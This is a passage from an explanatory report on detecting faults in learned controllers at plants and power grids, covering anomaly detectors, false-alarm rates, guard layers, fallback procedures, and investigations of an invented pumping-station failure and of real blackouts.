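One possible score is how much the networks disagree. If *ŝ*ₘ is the prediction of network *m*, and *s̄* is the average of all *M* predictions, then

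disagreement = (1/*M*) Σ ‖*ŝ*ₘ − *s̄*‖²

Networks tend to disagree where they had little data, so this is really another measure of unfamiliarity. Its advantage is that the software can compute it before the command takes effect. The prediction error also requires the actual outcome *s*:

prediction error = min ‖*s* − *ŝ*ₘ,ₖ‖²

In the version that Haider and colleagues tested, each of five networks predicts a range of outcomes, and the software draws 200 possible outcomes from each range. The letter *k* numbers these draws. The score depends on the draw closest to the actual outcome, out of all 1,000, so one close draw is enough for that outcome to count as normal.

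Suppose five networks predict that the tank will be 60.1%, 60.2%, 60.2%, 60.2% and 60.3% full in an hour, but a pump is worn and the level reaches only 59.7%. The networks all learned from a healthy pump, so they make nearly the same prediction, and their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.004. The squared error of even the closest prediction is 0.16, 40 times as large. An operator who monitored only disagreement would miss the worn pump.

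Haider and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments on four simulated machines: a cart balancing a pole, a running robot and two robot arms. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen moment from a disturbed period scores higher than one from a normal period. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Prediction error scored 0.85 to 0.96, while disagreement scored 0.48 to 0.74.

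Those results were for severe disturbances, such as changing the machine's mass or the strength of its commands by up to 100%. For changes of about 1%, prediction error scored between 0.47 and 0.58, close to guessing. Haider and colleagues considered these scores acceptable because such small changes hardly affected performance. Their reasoning holds for a simulated run of at most 1,000 steps, but a small error that lasts for months could wear out a pump or slowly spoil the water.

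### Drift and other patterns over time

Cumulative-sum change detection, or CUSUM, adds up deviations that are too small to matter individually. If *e*ₜ is the prediction error at time *t* and ν is its normal average, the running total is

*g*ₜ = max(0, *g*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − ν − *k*)

Subtracting the allowance *k* at every step pulls the total back towards zero during ordinary fluctuations. If the error stays more than *k* above normal, the total grows until it passes an alarm threshold.

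Suppose the errors are signed rather than squared, independent, and normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With *k* = 0.5 and a threshold of 5, CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 940 readings. A simple alarm for any error above 3.09 gives one once in 1,000 readings. If a fault then raises the average error by one standard deviation, CUSUM takes about 10 readings to detect it and the simple alarm takes about 55. But a single error of 4 sets off the simple alarm and adds only 3.5 to the CUSUM total, which may not be enough to reach its threshold, so operators have good reason to use both.

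CUSUM can't detect a fault that doesn't change the underlying score. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) showed this with disturbances that change the pattern of sensor noise without making it larger. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, produces a series of related errors, whereas the errors in ordinary noise are independent of each other.

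In Nasvytis and colleagues' simplest test, the ensemble's prediction error had an AUROC of about 0.5, and even with CUSUM added, it never raised an alarm within the 200 steps of a run. Their detector, DEXTER, checks whether many statistics calculated over the last ten steps are unusual, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. Its AUROC was 0.89 and 0.83 for two patterns of noise, and with CUSUM it raised an alarm after an average of 20 and 28 steps.

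DEXTER was worse at detecting sudden, severe faults. On the pole-balancing cart, the ensemble with CUSUM detected these within three steps on average, while DEXTER with CUSUM took at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore suggested combining the two. All of these tests were in simulation.

### Results from 2026

In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues published a comparison of eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of disturbance. The ensemble's prediction error had the highest average AUROC, 0.87, but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. It was slow because the alarm threshold was the highest score from normal operation, which disturbed runs often took a long time to exceed. A simpler detector using statistics from recent readings scored 0.84 and took 49 steps. For delayed readings, the best detector's AUROC was only 0.70.

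The study also identified a common mistake in evaluating detectors, which is to compare scores from different points in a run. Many scores rise during a normal run, so a detector can appear to have caught a fault halfway through when its score has only risen with time. One method's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when Mittag and colleagues compared each disturbed run with a normal run at the same moment. Operators could make the same mistake at a plant whose prediction errors rise every evening if they compared a faulty evening with a normal morning.

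In November, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) published a larger comparison, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, which tested fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks. Their new detector had an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the ensemble. The gap was larger for the weakest disturbances (0.923 against 0.827).

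The new detector's distinctive feature is that it compares how well one model predicts the process forwards with how well another predicts it backwards. A forward model alone did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend that version. Most of the benefit came from comparing each score with the normal score for that moment in the run and averaging over the last 20 steps. A plant could use both techniques with an existing process model.

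The new method was also about 127 times as fast as the ensemble. The speedup matters little for a plant whose controller acts once a minute, because even the ensemble needed less than a thousandth of a second per step.

None of these four studies used data from a power, water or process plant. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) comes closer, with tests on simulated papermaking and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements and 21 kinds of disturbance. Each run covers 48 simulated hours, and the fallback is a conventional predictive controller with tightened limits. But the paper compares controllers and ways of certifying them, and doesn't test alarms for a controller already in service. How well the detectors would work on a real plant is still unknown.

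### False alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose the pumping station's detector checks once a minute and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal readings. A year has 525,600 minutes, so staff get about 526 false alarms. If something really goes wrong five times a year and the detector catches 90% of these episodes, they also get 4.5 real alarms on average. The share of alarms that are real is

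4.5 / (4.5 + 526) ≈ 0.8%

or fewer than one in 100. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one normal reading in 117,000.

The detectors in the November study were far from this. Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds to flag about 5% of normal steps, which at one check a minute would be 72 false alarms a day. That setting is fine for comparing detectors, but no control room could work with it. In San Francisco, a surge of confirmation requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff, and frequent false alarms could overwhelm plant operators in the same way.

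#### Persistence rules

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several readings in a row are flagged as suspicious. If false flags were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce false alarms from 526 a year to about one in 2,000 years. But the same condition, such as unusual weather, often causes several false flags in a row.

Suppose half of all false flags are followed by another. The 526 flags then form about 263 separate runs, and a quarter of these last at least three minutes, which leaves about 66 false alarms a year. If the detector still catches 90% of real episodes, about 6% of its alarms are real. That is better, but the false alarms are still a heavy burden on staff.

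The rule also delays real alarms, especially for subtle faults. If a severe fault causes flags 90% of the time, getting three in a row takes about four minutes on average. For a slow leak that causes flags 30% of the time, it takes about 51 minutes, compared with just over three minutes if one flag is enough. These figures assume that the flags are independent during a fault.

Averaging scores over time involves a similar trade-off, since it makes detection more accurate but slower. For medium-strength disturbances, Mittag and colleagues found that averaging over 20 steps instead of using single scores raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but increased the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

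#### Choosing a threshold

Engineers usually set the threshold using data from normal operation that they did not use to train the detector. Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one reading in 117,000 will exceed the threshold takes about 350,000 independent readings without a false alarm, or eight months at one a minute. Consecutive readings are rarely independent, so it usually takes longer. The data may also contain failures that nobody noticed. If the water was already going stale during those eight months, the detector would treat that as normal.

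A single threshold can also be too strict for one operating mode and too loose for another. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applied CUSUM to driving data with a separate threshold for each mode. The separate thresholds detected changes sooner than a single threshold, with the same or fewer false alarms. A pumping station could use different thresholds for overnight refilling and the morning peak, if it had enough data for each.

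Another approach limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run instead of at each check. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence that a safety score is changing in a way the controller's safety argument rules out. If the argument's assumptions hold, the chance of a false alarm during a run stays below a chosen level, however long the run lasts. With daily runs and a limit of 1%, operators would expect at most four false alarms a year. The guarantee doesn't cover whether or how quickly the monitor detects a real problem.

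Operators can also set two thresholds. Readings above the lower one go into a file for engineers to review during working hours, and only readings above the higher one alert the person on shift. This records weak early signs of a new failure without interrupting the person on shift.

### Guard layers and their records

A guard layer checks each command before it reaches the equipment. This is particularly useful with learned controllers because standard training doesn't guarantee that they will stay within any limit. Bloor and colleagues note that limits in process plants must typically hold at every step, both in training and in service.

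Penalising unsafe behaviour during training may not be enough to prevent it. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built *RL2Grid*, a set of simulated control tasks, with European grid operators. When they penalised one learned controller for overloading lines, it overloaded them more severely than the unconstrained controllers did. The researchers suspect the penalties made the task too hard to learn.

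Adding a simple rule was much more effective. On a grid with 14 substations, the best ordinary learned controller kept the power on for 74% of a simulated month. This rose to 99% with the rule, which made the controller do nothing unless a line was above 95% of its capacity. On larger grids, every controller stayed below 20% even with the rule.

#### The shielded grid

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, from April 2026, Gitesh Malik tested a guard layer called a shield. Before each command takes effect, the shield simulates the grid one step ahead and predicts the load on every line as a fraction of its limit. It accepts the command only if

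max ρ̂ₗ ≤ ρₘₐₓ

where ρ̂ₗ is the predicted load on line *l* and ρₘₐₓ is 1, or 0.98 in the version in the appendix. Otherwise the shield blocks the command and substitutes a safer one, which may be to do nothing.

Malik compared a single policy with a two-level controller, in which a high-level policy chooses general changes to the grid and a lower layer carries them out. The tests used a small grid, where every run included a forced line outage, and a large grid on which the policies had not trained.

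| Grid | Controller | Average steps survived (out of 200) | Peak line load | Blocked commands per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with outage | Single policy | 50 | 1.21 | No shield |
| Small, with outage | Single policy and shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small, with outage | Two levels and shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large | Single policy | 200 | 0.88 | No shield |
| Large | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
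| Large | Two levels | 200 | 0.98 | No shield |
| Large | Two levels and shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

On the small grid, adding the shield tripled the single policy's survival time. But peak line loading still averaged 114% of the limit, although Malik describes the shield as enforcing hard limits. The outage probably overloaded some lines, and blocking a bad command can't relieve an existing overload. Because the shield looks one step ahead, it can also miss an overload that builds up gradually.

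On the large grid, all four controllers lasted the full 200 steps, so a log of outcomes alone would show no difference between them. Blocked commands are more informative. The two-level controller's shield blocked one command in four runs on the small grid but more than 12 per run on the large one, which suggests that the controller's policy was poorly suited to the new grid. Malik lists zero blocked commands for the controllers without a shield, but they had nothing to block commands, so those zeros are not comparable.

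These numbers are a useful illustration but not strong evidence. The paper is visibly a draft. Its text still contains an instruction to replace the figures, and it describes the shield-only controller inconsistently. The shield also used the simulator's own model of the grid, so its predictions were far more accurate than they would be on real equipment.

#### What the record should contain

The pumping station shows why recording interventions matters. On the expensive night, the interlock starts the pumps when the tank is a quarter full. An outcome log shows that the level stayed within limits and the supply was not lost, as on any ordinary night. The intervention record shows that the policy kept ordering slow pumping from 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. while the price stayed high, so engineers can start looking for the flaw the next morning.

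The risk can grow unnoticed if nobody tracks how often the policy needs the interlock. Suppose the interlock fails once in every 100 times it is needed. The town can expect to lose its water once in 100 years if the policy needs the interlock once a year, but once every two years if a retrained policy needs it 50 times a year. Even at the higher rate, there is a 60% chance of no loss in the first year, so the outcome log may show no change.

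Engineers need a record of both the command that the policy proposed and the one that the equipment received. The proposed command is evidence about the policy, but engineers have to give the process model the one that the equipment received. If they gave it the proposed command, every intervention would look like a fault in the pumps. It also helps to record the readings, the limit that triggered the intervention, the policy version and the detectors' scores.

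In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies similarly recommended logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, keeping enough detail to reconstruct decisions after an incident, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of staff and other machines.

### Running a controller without authority

Before a learned controller takes over, operators can run it in parallel with the conventional controller or person running the plant. The learned controller receives live readings and computes commands, but those commands don't reach the plant. Engineers then examine the moments when its commands differed from the ones actually issued. They can also pass its commands through a copy of the guard layer and count how many the layer would have blocked.

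A parallel run at the pumping station during the cold, windless week would probably have exposed the flaw, because the old controller would have filled the tank overnight while the learned one repeatedly proposed waiting. Nobody would have needed to anticipate a night of expensive electricity, as long as the trial included one.

Parallel running can't show what happens when the effects of the policy's commands accumulate. If the policy would let the tank fall to 20% but the old controller refills it at 40%, engineers never see how the policy behaves below 40%. They also can't find out whether the policy would make the pumps swing back and forth, because its commands never reach the pumps. During a six-month trial at ENEOS, operators applied the recommendations they accepted, which gave engineers some evidence about the consequences, but only for commands a person had approved.

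The same arrangement is useful after retraining. The old policy keeps control while the new one runs alongside it, and engineers look for conditions in which the new one is worse. They can also keep the conventional controller running in the background after the handover, so that it has up-to-date information if it needs to take over.

### Near misses and the switch to a fallback

Staff can learn about failure modes by regularly reviewing records of near misses, including blocked commands, manual takeovers, switches to the fallback and unexplained alarms. For each event, they can ask what would have happened if the protection had not worked. They can sometimes find out by repeating the event in a simulator with the guard layer switched off.

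Grouping the events by cause is more useful than counting them, because 50 interventions may share one cause, while a single unusual intervention may be the first sign of a different one. Reviewers should also examine measurements that the controller doesn't use and a random sample of quiet days. If they look only where an alarm has sounded, they will keep missing problems like the stale water.

The agencies' advice also covers what should happen when monitoring finds a problem. CISA and its partners recommend that operators:

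- define safe operating limits, and thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control
- compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real events
- limit AI control of equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before staff notice them
- add AI failures, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, to their existing safety procedures and incident plans

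This advice is sensible, but it leaves each operator with the difficult task of deciding what false-alarm rate is acceptable and how quickly a detector should respond. These choices depend on each other. If every alarm at the pumping station triggered the fallback, the 526 false alarms a year would cause more than one unnecessary switch a day. If staff had to confirm each alarm first, they might come to dismiss alarms because most would be false.

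The fallback can fail too. A conventional controller designed for ordinary conditions may also work badly on the unusual night that made the policy go wrong. The agencies also mention the risk that people who rarely run the pumps by hand lose practice. The tank may already be nearly empty when the fallback takes over, so engineers need to test the fallback from that level as well as from a normal one.

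## How do investigators establish that a failure is new?

To show that a failure is new, investigators must work out how it happened and then compare that mechanism with the ones already on record. If they accept the first plausible explanation, they may misclassify it as a known failure. They may also mistake a known failure for a new one if they search the records only for similar damage.

### Twenty restarts in one night

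An invented failure at the pumping station shows the order in which investigators work. The interlock that starts the pumps when the tank is a quarter full is joined by a second, which stops them when the level reaches 95% and lets them run again when it falls to 94%. One windy Sunday night, the pumps stop at midnight, restart ten minutes later, and repeat this cycle every 15 minutes. At 4:55 a.m., on the 20th restart, a motor burns out. Each start heats the motor's windings, and the manufacturer allows only two starts an hour. Staff run the other pump by hand, so the town keeps its water.

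In the morning, a technician finds that the level sensor reads two percentage points too high. This error seems to fully explain why the interlock kept stopping the pumps while the tank still had room, and why the policy kept restarting them to fill it. The obvious response is to replace the sensor and close the investigation.

#### Preserving the evidence

Engineers copy the records before anyone repairs or retrains anything. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a study of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, includes a general checklist that covers control-room recordings, operator logs, protection settings, and the system models staff were using. It also calls for accurate timestamps and protection against later changes to the files.

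For a learned controller, the engineers also need the exact version of the policy, the software that prepares its inputs, any random seed, and both the proposed and the final commands. A policy with 100,000 weights takes up less than half a megabyte, so there is little reason to keep only the latest version, even if the law allows it.

Next the engineers rebuild the timeline. The interlock's clock is four minutes slow, so its log seems to show the pumps stopping before the level reached 95%. They align the logs at the moment the motor current drops to zero, which appears in all of them. The corrected timeline shows that the electricity price fell below zero at 11 p.m. and that the policy ran the pumps at full speed from then on, however full the tank was.

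#### Replay and substitution

The engineers feed the recorded readings into the saved policy and compare its commands with the recorded ones. If the commands match, the engineers probably have the right version and all of its inputs. A mismatch could mean they have the wrong version, an input is missing, or the policy makes some choices at random.

Replay alone can't show what would have happened under different conditions. A corrected level reading might change a command, which would change the real level and every later reading. The engineers therefore connect the policy and the interlocks to a simulator of the tank and check that the simulation reproduces the 20 restarts before changing one thing at a time.

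| Single change | Restarts by 4:55 a.m. |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Sensor data: correct the level readings | 19 |
| Process conditions: use an ordinary night's electricity price | 0 |
| Policy: use the version from before the last retraining | 0 |
| Guard layer: release the pumps at 85% instead of 94% | 2 |

Correcting the sensor only delays the first stop by ten minutes. A short calculation explains why:

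time between restarts = *g*/*d* + *g*/(*p* − *d*)

Here *g* is the gap between the interlock's two settings, *d* is the rate at which the town drains the tank, and *p* is the rate at which the pumps fill it. With a gap of 1 percentage point, a drain rate of 6 points an hour and a fill rate of 18, the result is a quarter of an hour. A constant sensor error shifts both settings equally, so it doesn't change the gap. Staff should repair the sensor fault, but it didn't burn out the motor.

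Each of the other three changes would have saved the motor, so the failure had no single cause. It required a negative price, a policy that orders full speed at any level when the price is negative, and an interlock with a narrow gap.

Changing one thing at a time can also wrongly rule out a cause. If two faults could each cause the failure alone, removing only one won't prevent it. The engineers therefore run the reverse test by adding the sensor error to a simulation of an ordinary night. No restarts occur, so the error isn't sufficient to cause the failure either.

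#### Comparing the mechanism with the records

The hazard analysis lists "policy orders full speed when the tank is nearly full" and identifies the interlock as the protection. It doesn't cover what happens if the order persists for hours, so it omits the repeated restarts.

Investigators find nothing similar when they search the operator's log for burned-out motors, but when they search for more than two restarts an hour, they find a Sunday in May with seven restarts and no damage. The failure was already in the operator's records, but nobody had recognised it.

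The mechanism isn't entirely new either. Engineers have long known that frequent starts damage pumps, and a minimum rest time between starts is a standard remedy that would have saved this motor. By that test, the burned-out motor is a recurrence of a known problem. But a rest time would not correct the policy's response to negative prices, so the engineers should record that flaw separately.

Investigators also have to ask whether an earlier fix should have prevented the failure. In April, after the night when electricity stayed expensive, they had retrained the policy on a wider range of prices, but none below zero. They now rerun that night with the current policy, and it fills the tank in time, so the fix worked for its original purpose. But the version from before the retraining doesn't cause the restarts, so the retraining introduced the new flaw. The same question arises for Waymo's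 school-bus events after the recall, but outsiders can't run such tests on them.

#### Predicting the next case

The last step is to predict where else the failure will occur. Suppose a second station has the same policy, tank and pumps, but a healthy sensor and an interlock gap of five points. The formula predicts a restart every 75 minutes whenever the price is negative and the tank is nearly full. If the first station's bad sensor had caused the failure, the second station should not have had it. Its log for the same night shows restarts 75 minutes apart, which nobody had noticed because the motors can tolerate them.

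### Automating the diagnosis

Researchers have begun to define this work as a formal problem. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, start with a policy π, a simulator χ and a series of observations *Obs*. A function gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that the policy and a healthy system produced those observations. There is something to diagnose when

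consistent(*Obs*, π, χ) ≤ *T*

where *T* is a chosen threshold. A diagnosis is a set of assumed faults that would explain the observations. If the investigators know only how healthy parts behave, they can identify which part is abnormal, which may be enough for an urgent replacement. If they also have a description of how each part fails, they can explain how the fault led to the failure.

The problem is harder when observations are missing, when the policy or the environment is partly random, or when faults are intermittent. An intermittent fault may be present or absent at each step, so a run of 200 steps has 2²⁰⁰ possible fault histories.

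Natan and colleagues also published test cases from seven simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and playing the video game Pong. In each faulty run, the software sometimes or always replaces the action the policy chose with a different one. The pole task has three types of fault and each of the other tasks has ten, with up to 10,000 runs per task. These data will let researchers compare diagnostic methods, but Natan and colleagues didn't test any in the paper.

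All of these faults occur after the policy has chosen an action, as when a pump fails to respond to a command. At the pumping station, the pumps and interlocks worked as designed. If the simulator includes the interlocks, the observations are consistent with a healthy system, and by this definition there is nothing to diagnose. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) deals with sensor faults instead, using a simpler, transparent model in place of the policy, but its evidence comes from one policy in simulation.

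### Could any controller have succeeded?

Sometimes a controller fails because the task was impossible. If a burst main drains the tank faster than both pumps can fill it, retraining the policy won't help. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool for distinguishing impossible tasks from faulty policies.

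AIProbe generates varied environments and tasks by dividing the range of each variable into equal slices and sampling from every slice. A separate planning program then searches the simulator for any sequence of actions that completes each task. If the planner succeeds and the controller fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the controller. If the planner establishes that no solution exists, AIProbe attributes the failure to the environment.

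The researchers generated 10,000 combinations of environment and task per trial. They tested each controller before and after deliberately damaging it, for example by hiding an important observation.

| Average per trial | Impossible tasks | Failures on possible tasks, original controller | Failures on possible tasks, observation hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with lava | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |
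| Three agents sharing a space | 48 | 98 | 4,688 |
| Avoiding another aircraft | 25 | 263 | 120 |
| Flappy Bird, a video game | 933 | 268 | 833 |

In the lava tests, the original controller, which planned its route instead of using a learned policy, failed about 68% of the time, but only on tasks that no controller could have completed. Engineers who judged it by its failure rate alone would have tried to repair a controller that worked.

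In the aircraft task, the damaged controller failed less often than the original. Mehta and colleagues found that it flew faster and covered more distance, which happened to avoid collisions. A real defect can therefore reduce the number of failures. The paper's tables give the original controller from 54 to 483 failures, so the exact aircraft figures should be read with caution.

AIProbe's results are often inconclusive. In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 combinations. AIProbe also can't handle randomness, so it couldn't separate the causes of failure in a simulated walking robot that failed in 79% of its tests. The planner can try an action, see the result and go back, whereas a real controller gets only one attempt. A plan that happens to fill the tank just before an unannounced power cut therefore proves that success was possible, but not that the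 policy should have achieved it.

### The Blue Cut fire

Two investigations of power grids show how these steps work in practice. Both involved conventional controllers and protection systems, not learned ones.

On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused 15 short circuits on major power lines. Protective equipment cleared them normally, but four were followed by a loss of solar generation. The largest loss was nearly 1,200 megawatts, even though the short circuit that preceded it lasted only about 40 milliseconds and did not cut off any solar plant.

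NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) traced most of the loss to settings in the inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to alternating current. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Its investigators found three mechanisms behind the single event:

- About 700 megawatts disconnected because inverters calculated a frequency below 57 hertz from a briefly distorted signal. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz.
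- About 450 megawatts paused because the voltage fell below 90% of normal, as the inverters' settings required.
- About 100 megawatts disconnected because of excess direct current, for reasons that the manufacturers had not determined.

Key evidence for the frequency error came from a replay test, in which manufacturers fed the recorded electrical signals into their inverters. One inverter model calculated a frequency close to the 57-hertz limit. It had been set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds. Manufacturers had thought a reliability standard required inverters to disconnect immediately below 57 hertz, but the standard only allowed them to disconnect. The remedy was to make the inverters wait five seconds before disconnecting.

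Once the grid operator and the local utility knew what to look for, they found other cases. NERC lists 11 between August 2016 and May 2017, including the four on the day of the fire. None predates the fire, but this is weak evidence that no earlier cases occurred, because the monitoring system took a reading only about every four seconds and could miss brief losses.

The next large event to test the fix came in October 2017, when another wildfire caused two short circuits, which were followed by solar losses of 682 and 937 megawatts. The *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018), by NERC and WECC, the reliability body for western North America, found that no inverter had disconnected because of a frequency error. Inverters had again paused at low voltage, but very brief voltage spikes that their protection didn't filter out caused most of the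 disconnections.

The 2017 fix had worked, and a different mechanism had produced a similar loss. An investigator who classified events by outcome would have wrongly concluded that the fix had failed. But grid operators still needed to solve the wider problem. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more large losses between March and June 2024, again after faults that protective equipment had cleared normally.

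### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two experts from grid operators in unaffected countries. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel published the sequence of events in October 2025 and only then began to analyse root causes. This order makes it harder for investigators to select facts that suit a favoured explanation.

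ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes a blackout that began with rising voltage. Generators help to control voltage by absorbing reactive power. When high voltage made some generators disconnect, the grid lost that help, the voltage rose further, and more generators disconnected. The report lists losses of 355, 727 and 928 megawatts within 20 seconds. Within four seconds of the last loss, Spain's alternating-current links to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic defences cut off customers to save the grid, but they couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting demand tends to raise voltage further, as EPRI explains.

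The panel called the blackout the first of its kind because it had found no earlier blackout in the connected grid of continental Europe in which rising voltage and a cascade of generator disconnections occurred together. The panel based this judgement on how the blackout happened, and it is convincing because the usual defences didn't work.

It is less clear whether the blackout was the first of its kind in Europe or in the world. Euronews (2025) quotes ENTSO-E's chairman, Damian Cortinas, as saying that such an event had never happened before in Europe. In *Iberian Blackout Was ‘First Of Its Kind’, EU Expert Panel Concludes*, Kurmayer reports that Cortinas called it the first in the world. The panel's published reasoning supports only the narrower claim about continental Europe, since showing that it was the first anywhere would require a worldwide search.

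It also wasn't the only blackout from high voltage for long. North Macedonia had one in May 2025, which ENTSO-E's investigators also attributed to overvoltage, according to Balkan Green Energy News. EPRI notes that transformers there disconnected during the night. Whether the two blackouts share a failure mode depends on how broadly one defines the mode, but a defence against high voltage might have helped in both.

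### What makes the verdict uncertain for learned controllers

Even these well-funded investigations lacked some records. EPRI found no detailed measurements available for many of the devices that disconnected early in the Spanish blackout. Outside researchers had less data. NREL, a US energy laboratory, reported that the grid operators had not released their official measurements and that measuring units near the trouble were offline. Even with perfect measurements of the plant, investigators may be unable to reproduce a learned controller's decision if nobody saved the policy or the exact inputs it received.

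Retraining makes it harder to establish that a failure is new. If the operator has overwritten the policy that failed, investigators can test only its successor. If the successor doesn't fail, retraining may have removed the flaw, or the investigators' explanation of the failure may be wrong. They also can't tell whether a later failure is a recurrence or was introduced by the retraining.

An explanation can also fit all the records and still be wrong. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) shows how easily this happens when software has to choose the best-fitting fault from a list. On a healthy system, every fault on the list fits well if its size is close to zero, so the software always picks one. The paper's method can report that no fault on the list explains the data. Human investigators also need to be able to reach that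 conclusion, especially when a technician has already found a broken sensor.

A diagnosis is better tested by what it predicts than by how well it fits the original failure, because two explanations that fit equally well can predict different results in a new test. *FARL* (2026), which describes an automated system for designing reinforcement learning, requires each diagnosis to predict the effect of a change. Suppose a robot touches an object but rarely moves it to the target. If the reward is at fault, changing it should make the robot hold the object for longer, whereas if the robot's observations are at fault, changing them should produce more movement towards the target.

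### Was it foreseeable?

A new failure is not necessarily unforeseeable, because it may be absent from every record and still follow from facts the operator already had. Operators have an interest in treating new failures as unforeseeable, because it can seem unfair to hold anyone liable for a failure that nobody could have foreseen.

The expert panel on Spain's 2025 blackout did not assign liability, but the country's markets regulator has opened a series of cases against electricity companies (CNMC, 2026). The parties all call the blackout a "perfect storm" but disagree about who should have prevented it, according to Diari Catalunya's *CNMC expands investigations into 2025 blackout with 35 new sanctions*. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, blames a series of events far beyond the N-1 criterion, the standard rule that a grid must survive the loss of any one major component. It also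 says that some power plants failed to control voltage as required (*The SO presents its report*, 2025).

The power companies reply that the grid operator had been warned. According to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados, a speaker made the same point and named Iberdrola among the companies that had reported abnormal voltages. EPRI describes high voltage disconnecting generators in Spain for years. On April 22, six days before the blackout, voltage in the southwest rose by about 20 kilovolts in under two minutes, and some grid users were disconnected. Rouco, Echavarren and Lobato (2026) trace the warnings back to January 31 in *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*.

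These sources have interests too. Iberdrola and another power company, Endesa, paid for EPRI's review. According to a presentation by Rouco, they also commissioned a report on the blackout from the same three professors. This funding is a reason to check which facts each party emphasised, though it doesn't make the voltage records wrong.

The "unforeseeable" label has a serious defence. After a blackout, two voltage swings in the previous week look like obvious warnings, but at the time staff had to weigh them against many other irregularities. EPRI warns that hindsight can make a sequence of events look more predictable than it was. Rouco and colleagues found that watching the voltage over time isn't enough to detect the instability, and they proposed new measures for control rooms to use. No operator can analyse every combination of conditions, and one that expects punishment for each it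 misses may become less willing to share its records.

This defence is stronger for the exact sequence of events than for the underlying vulnerability. People could see that Spain had little equipment for controlling voltage quickly without predicting which generators would disconnect first. Many renewable plants didn't adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and staff switched important equipment by hand. Other grids with a lot of wind and solar power had already installed faster controls.

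Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by giving engineers who don't know the outcome only the information available before the failure, and asking which risks they would investigate. At the pumping station, the engineers would have the log from May, with its seven restarts, and a history of electricity prices. The operator could hardly call the burned-out motor unforeseeable if prices had often been negative. If prices had never been negative before that May, the operator could reasonably call the first night of restarts unforeseeable, but not the night that destroyed the motor.

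## How do incident classifications handle a failure that fits no category?

Most incident databases classify failures using a list of categories written in advance. When investigators find a new kind of failure, the person classifying it often has to choose between "other" and the nearest existing category. The database then records what made the failure new only if someone also described it in plain text.

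### Sorting by harm and sorting by mechanism

Categories let people count failures, compare operators or years, and warn others who may have the same problem. A scheme that suits one of these purposes can be poor for another, which is a reason to settle the purpose early. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) puts the policy goal first among seven aspects of designing a reporting system.

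*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes schemes that record why an incident occurred from schemes that record what harm it did. A harm-based scheme would classify the burned-out motor at the invented pumping station as "equipment damage, no loss of supply", the same as a motor ruined by a leaking roof. A regulator adding up losses needs that category. A scheme based on mechanism would group the motor with the night in May when the pumps restarted seven times and nothing broke. The operator of a similar station needs to see that connection, but a database limited to actual harm would omit the May night.

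Sidhu and colleagues argue that a database can benefit from several classification schemes because each helps answer a different question. That is reasonable, but coders have to apply the schemes to the incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms and near harms, hosts several taxonomies, and nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

### What three schemes record

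The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an **AI incident** as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An **AI hazard** is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so a near miss at a power plant can count as a hazard.

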